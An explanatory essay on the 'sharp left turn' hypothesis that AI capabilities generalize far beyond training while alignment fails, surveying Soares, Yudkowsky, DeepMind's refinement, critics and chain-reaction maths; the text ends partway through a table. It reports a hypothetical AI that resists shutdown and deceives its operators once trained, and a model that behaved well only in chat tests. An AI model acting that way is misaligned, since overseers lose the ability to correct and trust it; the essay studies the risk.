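# The sharp left turn: the claim that AI capabilities will suddenly generalize far beyond training

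## What the sharp left turn claims

The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's capabilities will at some point start to work far outside anything its developers trained it for, while its alignment fails to carry over. A system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, named the idea in June 2022, building on arguments by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

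In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares imagines a team whose AI gets good enough at unfamiliar problems to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it more or less threatens the world by itself. Its developers probably never train it for the things it does most skillfully. Soares compares this with the Moon landing, which people achieved with brains that had evolved for other problems, without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

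Soares predicts that the system's good behaviour will prove shallow at the same time. He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. At first, the systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. They also answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer anything else, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training still works in new situations because it helps the system see the world accurately. But the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful.

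### Training, generalization and alignment

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers usually train them by gradient descent. They run the network on some examples, measure the error, calculate which small change to each number would reduce it, make those changes and repeat.

The training distribution is the range of situations and tasks on which this process runs. If a learner driver has practised only in daylight on dry suburban streets, those conditions are the training distribution. Generalization is good performance outside that range, as when the same driver copes with a wet motorway at night. Soares means much broader generalization, closer to a driver who has never seen an aircraft working out how to build one.

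Yudkowsky and Soares often reason about AI by comparing its training with natural selection. In this comparison, an outer optimizer is a process that shapes a learner from outside, and an inner learner is a product of that process that itself learns or searches. For example, a sheepdog breeder who keeps only the pups of the best herders is an outer optimizer. The breeder never has to show any dog where the gates are, and a dog that works this out on its own farm is an inner learner. Natural selection and gradient descent are both outer optimizers, and the human brain is an inner learner that natural selection produced. People have long disputed how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

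Alignment can also fail to generalize, because a model may learn something from training other than what its developers wanted. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers reinforce good behaviour in training and hope that the same tendencies appear in use. It cites a case in which researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards the answers people prefer, to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Soares's prediction concerns a far larger gap than the one between these two uses.

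### Where the claim comes from

The argument appeared in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) on 5 June 2022, ten days before Soares's post. It lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability, would kill everyone. Several of these reasons are parts of the sharp left turn argument. Yudkowsky's central statement is "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He holds that a fairly simple core of general intelligence explains why capable minds work, and that alignment has no comparable core. He also expects fast gains in capability, which would break many of the assumptions behind earlier alignment work at about the same time.

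*AGI Ruin* also gives a reason to think that developers will want systems that generalize this far. For some of the tasks people might most want a powerful AI to do, such as building nanotechnology, a million failed attempts would be too dangerous or expensive, so developers can't train the system on the task itself. The system has to learn on cheaper, safer tasks and transfer the ability, and its alignment has to transfer too.

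Soares cut his post from a longer draft, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, and wrote that he was not terribly happy with it. At the key point he says he is summarizing his position instead of arguing for it, so the post is better read as a statement of his view than as a full defence. In a follow-up, Soares broke the view into three parts: the system slides into what he calls a capabilities "well", a basin that many forms of training pull it towards; alignment does not generalize as well at that point; and the slide is likely to break many of the alignment properties the system already had.

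### What would count as evidence

Soares uses "the sharp left turn" to mean, roughly, an AI gaining intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers often take the term to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. Soares rejects that reading in a footnote. Self-improvement is one way the turn could happen, but it isn't required, since humans surpass other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them.

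Soares also says that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He notes that chimpanzees follow and learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. Suppose someone enhanced both animals until they understood inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. The chimpanzee's advantage with human cues would give no particular reason to think it would be more willing than the squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of fitness. Similarly, Soares expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn and this improvement to create a false sense of security.

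The logic is sound as far as it goes, since knowing what people consider right is a capability that a system can have whatever its goals. But the argument also sets aside the evidence that developers can most easily collect, and Soares anticipates the objection that this makes the claim unfalsifiable. He answers that he does not plan to ignore evidence and is only naming in advance some results that he considers weak evidence either way, partly so that he can point back to the post when people cite them. He concedes that his model has an inconvenient property: most of the evidence that could have served as a warning is already in, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

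Soares names two things that could change his mind early enough to redirect his work. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines his model. The other is watching AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he does not specify the thresholds and says only that he hopes to know them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that arrived without a turn would also convince him, but too late. The first two are weak tests because one requires a theory that did not exist when he wrote and the other depends on his own judgment.

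Critics continued to make this complaint after Soares's post. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The complaint does not refute Soares, because a prediction about a one-time transition can be true and still offer few ways to check it beforehand. But it is a good reason to break the prediction into parts small enough to test.

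### The separate claims

Four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this two months later. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the hypothesis into three claims and attached two optional ones to the first:

- **Claim 1:** Capabilities generalize far. An AI system performs well in many domains for which nobody optimized it, with no tuning for each domain.
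- **Claim 1a (optional):** Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** The change comes as a discrete transition, not continuously.
- **Claim 2:** Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
- **Claim 3:** Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

Claim 1 matters to the danger because nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity. A system that could do so would have to use abilities it had learned for other purposes. Claim 2 can come true in two ways. A new system may get its ability from a mechanism that the old techniques never touched, or it may use the same mechanisms and reach a qualitatively higher level because it is larger. Claim 3 can also come true in two ways. People may fail to notice the change, because it is too fast or because they are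 not paying attention, or they may notice it and be unable to make enough progress on alignment in the time left.

Claims 1a and 1b describe a more dangerous situation, but claim 1 can be true without either. Suppose developers train a model only to write software. Without any training in other subjects, it becomes competent at chemistry in its first year of use, contract law in its second and planning supply routes in its third, improving a little each month. Claim 1 is true because the model has generalized far beyond its training. Claim 1a is false because the skills arrived a year apart, and claim 1b is false because no month saw a jump. If all three skills had improved gradually together, 1a would be true and 1b would still be false. If only chemistry had improved sharply, within a single week, the model would have made a discrete jump, but 1a would still be false because the skills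 didn't arrive together.

The slow model's developers have three years to watch, test and retrain it. Claims 2 and 3 might still be true of it, but each would need its own support, because finding that capabilities generalize far does not establish either claim.

People seldom separate these possibilities in debate. *Continuity Assumptions* points out that someone could expect AI progress to be continuous over time but discontinuous in how general the systems are, though views on the two tend to go together. It suggests that these views may rest on deep-seated intuitions that come more from how a person does mathematics than from particular observations of the world. If so, this helps explain why the same evidence so often fails to change either side's mind.

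The danger does not depend on the full set of claims either. In a later comment on their post, one of the four described the sharp left turn as a special case of a more widely shared account of AI risk. That account requires claims 1 and 3 and only a weaker form of claim 2, but not claims 1a or 1b.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

Some readers of Soares's post wanted to know how sharp the turn had to be. One commenter saw this as a major crux, because some alignment plans rely on building an AI that is slightly smarter than humans but not yet dangerous, and a sharp enough turn would carry AI past that stage almost instantly. But a change can be sudden in calendar time, per unit of training, or in its practical effect, and it can easily be sudden in one of these ways without the others.

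Most writing on AI "takeoff", the course of events as powerful AI develops, focuses on how quickly it happens. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the main definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time between an AI of roughly human level and one vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses economic output. In his slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

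Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, the jump equals about ten years of progress. This measures how surprising the jump is relative to the trend, which can differ from how quickly takeoff happens. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a discontinuous one, because AI helps develop further AI throughout a smooth takeoff but only near the end of one with a late jump.

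In the comparison with evolution, Yudkowsky describes a human takeoff of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in, and calls it very fast. He means fast relative to natural selection, which works one generation at a time, and 50,000 years is only 2,000 generations of 25 years each. Quintin Pope, a critic of the whole comparison, also describes the claimed speed relative to the optimization process in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He summarizes the claim as saying that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, which works from small random batches of data) creates some inner process that gains capabilities much faster than SGD can put them in, and that the AI's abilities then explode within a tiny "SGD time frame".

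How many days that would take depends on how fast the hardware runs the training. The ratio bears directly on claim 2 regardless of the number of days. Developers do much of their alignment work through training updates, and a system that changes a great deal between updates can change faster than the updates correct it.

An AI's practical effects can change suddenly even when its capabilities improve gradually. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses the example of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. The tool's reputation changed quickly when it ran on the model Opus 4.5, and people grew excited about how much of software development it could automate. Yet the essay finds no sign that Opus 4.5 was more than another improvement on earlier versions. Coding skill had risen gradually until people could hand over whole projects. Because the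 evidence is people's excitement, it shows how such a change feels better than it shows how large the change was. Still, an AI may suddenly become able to outwit its overseers even if its intelligence rises smoothly.

Soares's own view fits none of these meanings neatly. Before he named the sharp left turn, he complained that people misread him when they applied the word "discontinuity" to his position. In a conversation reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says that different teams will build AI in different ways, and that some systems will improve very steeply soon after they start working. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. He says that nobody claims there was a great break in its learning curve, but that it was also not just its predecessor AlphaGo with a little more training. The developers had taken the design apart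 and rebuilt it, and the new system learned along a much steeper curve. Grace replied that this was roughly what she had meant. By a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the system before it, and she thought a jump within a single system's training was important only if it led to that.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares' argument depended even less on sudden progress. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that thresholds do not matter much to their argument and that the speed of takeoff does not change the outcome. They still think progress could speed up suddenly once a laboratory finds some missing piece, and they treat that possibility as a reason to act soon.

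Speed matters a good deal, though, to the people who would have to respond. Another commenter on Soares's 2022 post argued that if capabilities grew gradually, developers could keep supplying training data and correct each alignment failure as it appeared. The commenter added that beyond some level of ability, people could no longer tell whether a system's outputs were aligned, and so could not correct them. One careful team's gradual pace also would not protect against another team increasing capabilities all at once, the commenter argued.

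## Why a structured world might favour one general method

If capabilities are going to generalize far beyond training, practice on one set of problems has to produce skill at very different ones, and that needs an explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares both think, roughly, that the world is orderly enough for one way of thinking to work almost everywhere, and that enough training of almost any kind pushes a learner towards it.

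### The argument in steps

Items 21 and 22 of *AGI Ruin* contain most of the argument, and Soares added the image that people now attach to it. Both wrote it compactly, but it comes apart into five steps:

1. The world has regularities, and many of them hold across domains. Objects persist when nobody is looking at them, causes come before effects, and large systems consist of parts that follow simpler rules.
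2. A learner that gets these regularities wrong makes bad predictions, and training uses the errors to correct it. This applies to its methods as well as its beliefs. If it responds badly to evidence, its predictions keep failing until gradient descent changes how it responds.
3. Training on very different tasks therefore teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
4. Those lessons share a simple structure, Yudkowsky's core of general intelligence, so one compact method can do the work of many special-purpose ones.
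5. A learner pushed far enough adopts the common method, and can then apply it to problems that never came up in training.

Soares places the common method at the bottom of a capabilities well, or "attractor well". Learners slide into it as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, wherever you drop it. He says natural selection reached general intelligence without understanding or foresight because most paths lead down into the well. He adds that a mind needn't fall very far to do impressive things. Humans, for example, beat chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills without being especially lawful thinkers in any absolute sense.

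That last remark fits poorly with a sudden turn. If falling partway into the well already brings large benefits, the well has sloping sides and a learner could go down them gradually. The image explains why learners end up in the same place, but not how quickly they get there.

Step 2 is the best supported of the five, though it establishes less than it seems to. Training corrects a network only on the tasks it tests. A network trained to forecast the weather is corrected on rain but never on how proteins fold, so anything it learns that helps with proteins has to be a method rather than facts about weather. The argument needs training to produce a reusable method, but training might produce only a very large store of knowledge about weather.

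Yudkowsky's simplest example of a shared method is driving. Developers can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every way of driving a red car also works on a blue one.

People disagree about how far such sharing extends, since driving and organic chemistry have much less in common than two cars do. Experiments on transfer and comparisons of different networks' internal representations can address this question better than argument can.

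### The comparison with arithmetic

Soares compares the common structure to the laws of arithmetic. If four people pool their bags of apples and two people divide the pile between them, we can use arithmetic to work out how many apples each gets. The same few rules apply to coins, sheep or days of leave, so nobody has to learn separate rules for each.

Multiplication shows why a compact method also generalizes further. A table with the product of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The procedure for long multiplication fits on a page, reproduces every entry, and also works on nine-digit numbers, which the table leaves out. A learner that replaces the table with the procedure saves space and can also multiply numbers it was never trained on.

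The comparison also explains why Yudkowsky expects isolated exceptions to break down. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines developers taking a system that has done enough arithmetic for its machinery to reflect the common core of arithmetic, then training it to answer 555 to 222 + 222. A table could keep that wrong entry forever, but a general procedure tends to expose it, because 222 + 221 is 443 and adding one gives 444. Yudkowsky uses the example to criticise attempts to train an AI to accept shutdown, but the point also applies to ordinary mistakes.

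Arithmetic is a very favourable case, though. Its rules are few and exact, and mathematicians wrote them down long ago. Nobody has written down such rules for designing an experiment or running a hospital. "Thinking well" may be one method with many uses, or it may be a convenient label for many partly overlapping skills.

### No free lunch, and short descriptions

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out a best general method. David Wolpert proved one for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. All learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when results are averaged over every possible problem, with equal weight on each.

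Suppose eight boxes each hold a black or a white ball, and you open seven and find only white balls. Of the 256 ways to fill the boxes, two match what you have seen, one with a white ball in the last box and one with a black. If all 256 are equally likely, a guess of "white" for the last box is right half the time, the same as before you opened any boxes.

The theorem is correct, but it gives equal weight to every possible arrangement, and almost all of them are noise. Among all strings of a given number of bits, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short descriptions. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over problems with no pattern. Real text and photographs compress well because they do have patterns, and in a world like that, a method that expects patterns can beat one that doesn't.

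So the theorems don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but they don't support their argument much either. The argument depends on different domains sharing structure, and the weather and the stock market could both be full of patterns that take different methods to find.

Description length gives a way to measure the benefit of sharing one method across domains. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best hypothesis *H* is the one that minimizes *L(H) + L(D|H)*. Here *L(H)* is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and *L(D|H)* is the number of further bits needed to specify the data *D* given the hypothesis. If a hundred domains share a method, the total includes that method once instead of including a hundred separate methods.

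Gradient descent, however, reduces error rather than this total, and any preference for short solutions comes indirectly, for instance from the network's design or a penalty on large weights. A short method may also be too slow to use. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the shorter ones. AIXI can be defined in a few lines, but no physical computer could run it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* treats the poor record of practical approximations to AIXI as a reason, perhaps a slight one, to doubt that effective general intelligence is possible, though its author remains convinced that it is.

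### When one method becomes cheaper

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a separate solver needs 10 units of resources for each domain, where the resource could be bits, network capacity or training effort. A general method needs 200 units once, plus 2 for each domain to fit it to the local facts.

| Domains | Separate solvers | General method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 | 210 |
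| 25 | 250 | 250 |
| 50 | 500 | 300 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 400 |

The general method takes fewer resources than special-purpose tricks once a learner's job covers more than 25 domains, and the difference grows by 8 units with each additional domain. Special-purpose tricks are therefore the better choice only for narrower jobs.

Training might still not find the general method, because gradient descent doesn't compare the two columns. It makes small changes that reduce the error immediately, so whether it finds the general method depends largely on whether part of that method is useful without the rest.

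Suppose the method has three parts, each useful alone. Part A takes 20 units of effort to learn and saves 4 per domain, so it reduces total effort beyond 5 domains. Part B takes 60 and saves 3, so it helps beyond 20 domains. Part C takes 120 and saves only 1, so it helps beyond 120. A learner that meets more and more domains would pick up A early, B later and C much later. At 25 domains, where the two columns tie at 250, a learner with A and B needs only 155. It would have become more general when it picked up each part, and would not change at 25 domains.

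The parts might instead give no benefit until all three are in place. With 100 domains, the complete method would reduce the total from 1,000 to 400, but each small step towards it would only increase the total. A learner that takes only small steps that lower the total would therefore stay where it is. If it somehow reached the complete method, it would improve all at once.

Assuming that the parts of a general method are useless alone makes the change abrupt, but it also makes the method harder for training to find. Anyone who expects a sharp turn by this route has to explain how training builds the parts before they improve performance. One possible answer is that large networks have enough spare capacity to keep a part that does little, and that the part may help slightly on some of the training data while the others develop. That could happen, but it weakens the assumption that the parts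 are useless alone.

Developers already train language models on text about thousands of subjects. If the crossover were as low as 25, the pressure towards shared methods would have been strong for years, and models might already have passed it. A turn that is still to come would need a much higher fixed cost, or something that broad training on text doesn't supply.

### Must a general agent have a model of the world?

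A 2025 theorem supports one part of the argument. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an agent could be good at many goals using only a collection of reflexes, with no world model. A world model here means information that someone could use to predict the results of each action.

Richens and colleagues studied a simple setting. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state in full, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences, such as reaching the door, then fetching the key, then returning. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance. They proved that an observer could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from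 such an agent's choices alone. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. For example, pulling a lever might open a door with some unknown probability. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. The observer then raises the cut-off from 30 to 40, 50 and so on. If a competent agent changes its bet at around 70, the probability is about 70 percent. The observer can therefore work out the probability from the agent's behaviour, without knowing its internal structure.

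The theorem supports the idea that broad competence forces a learner to pick up the structure of its environment. But "general" in the theorem means able to reach many goals in one unchanging environment. Soares's argument depends on an AI that can cope with environments it has never met, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't show that a network keeps its model in one place or reasons with one procedure, since an observer might recover the same probabilities from many separate habits.

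The theorem gives no reason to expect suddenness either. For a fixed failure rate, the bound it guarantees on the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the goals' length, so goals four times as long halve it. The one sharp boundary is between tasks with one-step goals, which an agent can pursue without a world model, and tasks with longer goals. The theorem doesn't describe how an agent's abilities change during training.

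### The size of the constants

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, accepted much of the argument in a comment on Soares's post but thought it had a gap. He agreed that there is a lot of logical structure in how to think accurately, as in solving scientific problems, and in how to pursue goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. He asked for the best reason to believe that AI systems won't learn something close to the first well before they learn the second. His impression was that Yudkowsky regards the two as basically the same structure, and he asked which intuitions or theorems supported that.

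Ngo then imagined someone making a similar argument before the industrial revolution: matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, and people will soon command superhuman amounts of energy, so they will soon create superhuman amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the prediction fails because making matter takes so much energy. Even with perfect efficiency, one kilogram takes about 25 terawatt-hours, roughly the electricity a small European country uses in a year.

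The objection applies to the whole argument for a common method, as the invented costs show. If the fixed cost rises from 200 to 200,000 and the structure stays the same, the crossover moves from 25 domains to 25,000. One method is still best eventually, but a learner might complete every training programme that anyone can afford, and become very capable, without reaching the crossover. The five steps don't establish where the crossover falls, and that determines whether the conclusion is about the next few years or an idealized limit.

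Yudkowsky's text does suggest why he would link accurate thinking to goal pursuit. *AGI Ruin* says there is a single bucket of answers to questions such as what the environment is like, how to find out, and which of the learner's outputs would cause the world to have certain properties. Someone who can answer that last question well is a good planner. But planning well for a given objective is different from holding one objective over time and protecting it, and Ngo's example of avoiding shutdown involves the second. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't close this gap, because it shows that an agent good at many goals has a world model but doesn't establish whether a system with an excellent world model pursues anything.

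### Whether generality is all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, which would be a reason to expect a jump. Ruthenis doesn't speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, but thinks this belief separates people like them from most AI researchers. *Continuity Assumptions* similarly distinguishes people who expect "true discontinuities" from people who expect only "steep bits".

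Ruthenis starts with two analogies. The first is Turing-completeness, an example of an ability that is either present or absent. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time, but a system that falls even slightly short can't. The second is probability theory, which illustrates how some abilities can take only one form. A short list of requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty allows only one set of rules, so anything that reasons correctly has to follow them.

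These show that such a property could exist. Probability theory is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it specifies how far evidence should shift your belief in a hypothesis but not how to come up with one.

Ruthenis then argues that humans have the property. People can model any mathematical object and can group simpler objects into new ones, as when they treat chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The new object follows different rules from its parts, and people can learn those too. Limited memory restricts this ability only in degree, and pen and paper can ease the limit. Ruthenis says an agent also needs this ability because the world is too big to model in full detail. The agent has to work with summaries, and it can't know beforehand what kind the next problem will require.

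Ruthenis thinks every step of general reasoning takes some objective as its input, and that goal-directedness is therefore inseparable from intelligence. But the objective can change from one moment to the next, so a system could need an objective for each problem without keeping the same one across problems. Ngo's question therefore remains mostly unanswered.

Ruthenis predicts a jump in the AI's mechanism, but capability would follow later. When the general component first forms, it may have little computing power, the rest of the system may seldom use it, and older habits may override it. Modern humans similarly spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilizations. In theory, developers could study the AI while it is general but still weak.

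Ruthenis doubts that they would manage it, for reasons that don't all depend on speed. A weak general system would still behave mostly like its non-general predecessors, so experiments on it would mostly teach researchers about the older, non-general mechanisms. There may also be an overhang, meaning ability or resources that go unused until one missing piece arrives. Language models became very capable without much training in pursuing goals. If developers learned to add the missing component, the first system to have it would also have far more computing power and training than it needed, and the two jumps could come within a few steps of the same training run.

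### Replies to Ruthenis

In a comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a reader who posts as cfoster0 objected to the Turing-completeness analogy. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, a row of cells that turn on and off according to a tiny table of rules, meets it. There is also no higher threshold of the same kind. General-purpose computers crossed this one decades ago, and people have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without producing a great leap in intelligence. If cognition works similarly, we have already passed the important threshold, and progress comes from accumulating better concepts and techniques.

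Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use any new concept the system constructs, and that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite. Ruthenis gave the example of someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, is told the rules, and has an hour to think before playing. That person would soon see that the centre is a good square, and Ruthenis thinks they would work this out by examining the rules, before playing any games in their head. On this account, a system without general intelligence needs real or simulated experience before it can use a concept it has just formed. cfoster0 replied that animals build abstractions too, and that people look so different because language and culture have given them much more to work with.

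Another commenter made a concession that I find more damaging to the argument for a jump.

This reader agreed that universality is binary, meaning a system either can in principle model anything or can't. But the underlying quantities, such as how complex and general a system's learned rules of thumb are, should grow fairly continuously. The system becomes universal when they pass some level, and nothing else has to change at that moment. The reader thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 had already passed that level.

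A system could cross a threshold without a jump in ability, just as a student whose score rises from 49 to 50 goes from failing to passing while knowing barely more than before. Ruthenis therefore needs crossing the threshold to cause something further, and proposes that a universal system can build new concepts out of its own earlier ones and so keep improving without outside correction. The commenter accepted that this would be a new feedback loop, but pointed out that others already exist, including AI that helps researchers build better AI, and said it wasn't clear why the new one should be so much stronger. Ruthenis replied that existing scientific data probably already imply many undiscovered results, so a system could make progress by thought alone, faster than people make it by experiment. The disagreement had then moved from whether a threshold exists to how much a system gains by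 crossing it.

Ruthenis admits that it is difficult to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. A language model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj, though it has almost certainly never seen that name used as a variable. Ruthenis thinks the model is filling in a ready-made template with a slot for any name, and that language models do everything this way, with templates for whole subjects stacked on top of simpler ones. A model with enough of these templates would look general from the outside. In 2023 Ruthenis could also point to the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models, but that evidence is now out of date.

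The commenter who stressed smooth growth proposed removing every trace of some scientific field from the training data, then checking whether the AI could invent the field when given the problems that gave rise to it. Ruthenis worried that a small discovery might only require interpolating between known ideas, while a large one would be beyond most humans, who are general by definition. Ruthenis thought a suitable test should exist between these extremes but didn't know how to choose it. The difficulty is a fair one, but it leaves the theory, as it stands, compatible with a wide range of results. Another reader of the essay predicted that good tests would show modest fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, in the language models of 2023, and that its growth would be closer to continuous than to sudden.

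Some writers reject the idea that general intelligence is a single property. The 2026 philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that this ability is a unified capacity. It expects AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to combine deep insight with surprising errors within a single domain. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates what a lack of general intelligence could look like by giving social, spatial and scientific intelligence separate scores from 0 to 100, which could be as uneven as 0, 42 and 98.

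A system could apply one method everywhere and still perform unevenly because it knows far more about some subjects than others. Uneven performance alone therefore doesn't refute a common method, but it counts against the prediction that a system will become capable in every domain at the same time. If performance remained uneven across domains where the system had equal knowledge and practice, the case for a common method would be much weaker.

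Another commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* took a middle position. The commenter thought it strange to score GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as a zero for general intelligence, and suggested modelling general intelligence as the sum of a geometric series instead of a switch. The series starts with an amount *a*, and each later term is *r* times the one before. For *r* below 1, the total is *a*/(1 − *r*), which is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* at 0.8 and 10*a* at 0.9. At 1 the total has no finite value. So *r* can rise at a steady rate while the total climbs, then climbs steeply, and then grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. Someone watching the total would see it double as *r* went from 0.8 to 0.9, and one more step of the same size would bring *r* to 1.

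## How gradual improvement could produce a sudden jump

The series that the commenter proposed also describes a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms, and the series gives the total number of neutrons. Adding a little more uranium takes the reaction smoothly from dying out to running away, though the individual neutrons are no more powerful than before. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, and call this a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying quantity near some critical value causes a large change in the outcome.

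An AI's abilities might jump in a similar way even while its developers improved it steadily. Improvements might start to produce enough further improvements that the process sustained itself. Developers might fix a single weak skill that had made the others nearly useless. Or a general method might replace the narrow tricks a network had relied on.

### Improvements that cause further improvements

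Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of the same size. Those lead to *k*² more, then *k*³, so the total is *T* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, where the terms after the first add up to *kT*. So *T* = 1 + *kT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *k*).

Raising *k* by 10 percent, from 0.9 to 0.99, increases the total from 10 to 100. If *k* is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, and the total grows at a constant rate without limit. If *k* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

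The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) does the same calculation for neutrons. If *k* is 0.6, then 100 neutrons produce 60, those produce 36, and the reaction dies out within about a dozen generations. A source that adds 100 neutrons every generation holds the level at 250. With *k* at 0.986, the same source would hold it at about 7,100.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in small steps. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time it would keep climbing. That pull raised *k*, the average number of neutrons each neutron led to in the next generation, to 1.0006. The radiation doubled every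 two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. If *k* had been 0.9994, each neutron would have led to about 1,700 in total and the reaction would have faded.

How fast a reaction grows also depends on how long each generation takes. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, so a generation in Chicago lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Generations were this slow because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, some by a minute or more. If *k* had been about 0.65 percent higher, the reaction could have sustained itself without the late neutrons and would have grown too fast for anyone to control. Another page of the supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, stresses how narrow this margin is.

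The same distinction applies to AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, concludes that modellers have neglected how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If *k* is 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes more than three and a half years if each round means building a new model over six months, but only seven weeks if a round takes a week. The study also shows that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero, which it considers very unlikely. It describes a more plausible path in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a faster exponential rate, and eventually levels off. It adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

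For AI to cross this threshold, *k* has to rise above 1 and stay there after the easy improvements run out. In Chicago, the team controlled *k* with the rod, and the neutrons didn't affect it. With AI, each improvement could raise *k* by making the system a better researcher, or lower it by leaving only harder discoveries. A system can therefore start above the threshold and still stop improving. Suppose *k* starts at 1.2 and falls by 5 percent every round. It drops below 1 by the fifth round, and the total comes to about 14, less than the 20 that a steady 0.95 would give.

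*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, similarly objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. Someone who expects an exception therefore needs a reason beyond the existence of the loop. Yudkowsky also conceded in 2008 that self-improvement would be less regular than a nuclear pile, because nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggested that one could still ask what the average *k* was.

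A reactor approaching the threshold gives clear warnings if its operators plot the right number. The raw neutron count is a poor guide because it climbs ever more steeply, with no obvious point at which the reactor becomes critical. Operators therefore divide the starting count by the current count, which gives a number that falls to zero at the threshold. The handbook has this example:

| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count ÷ current count |
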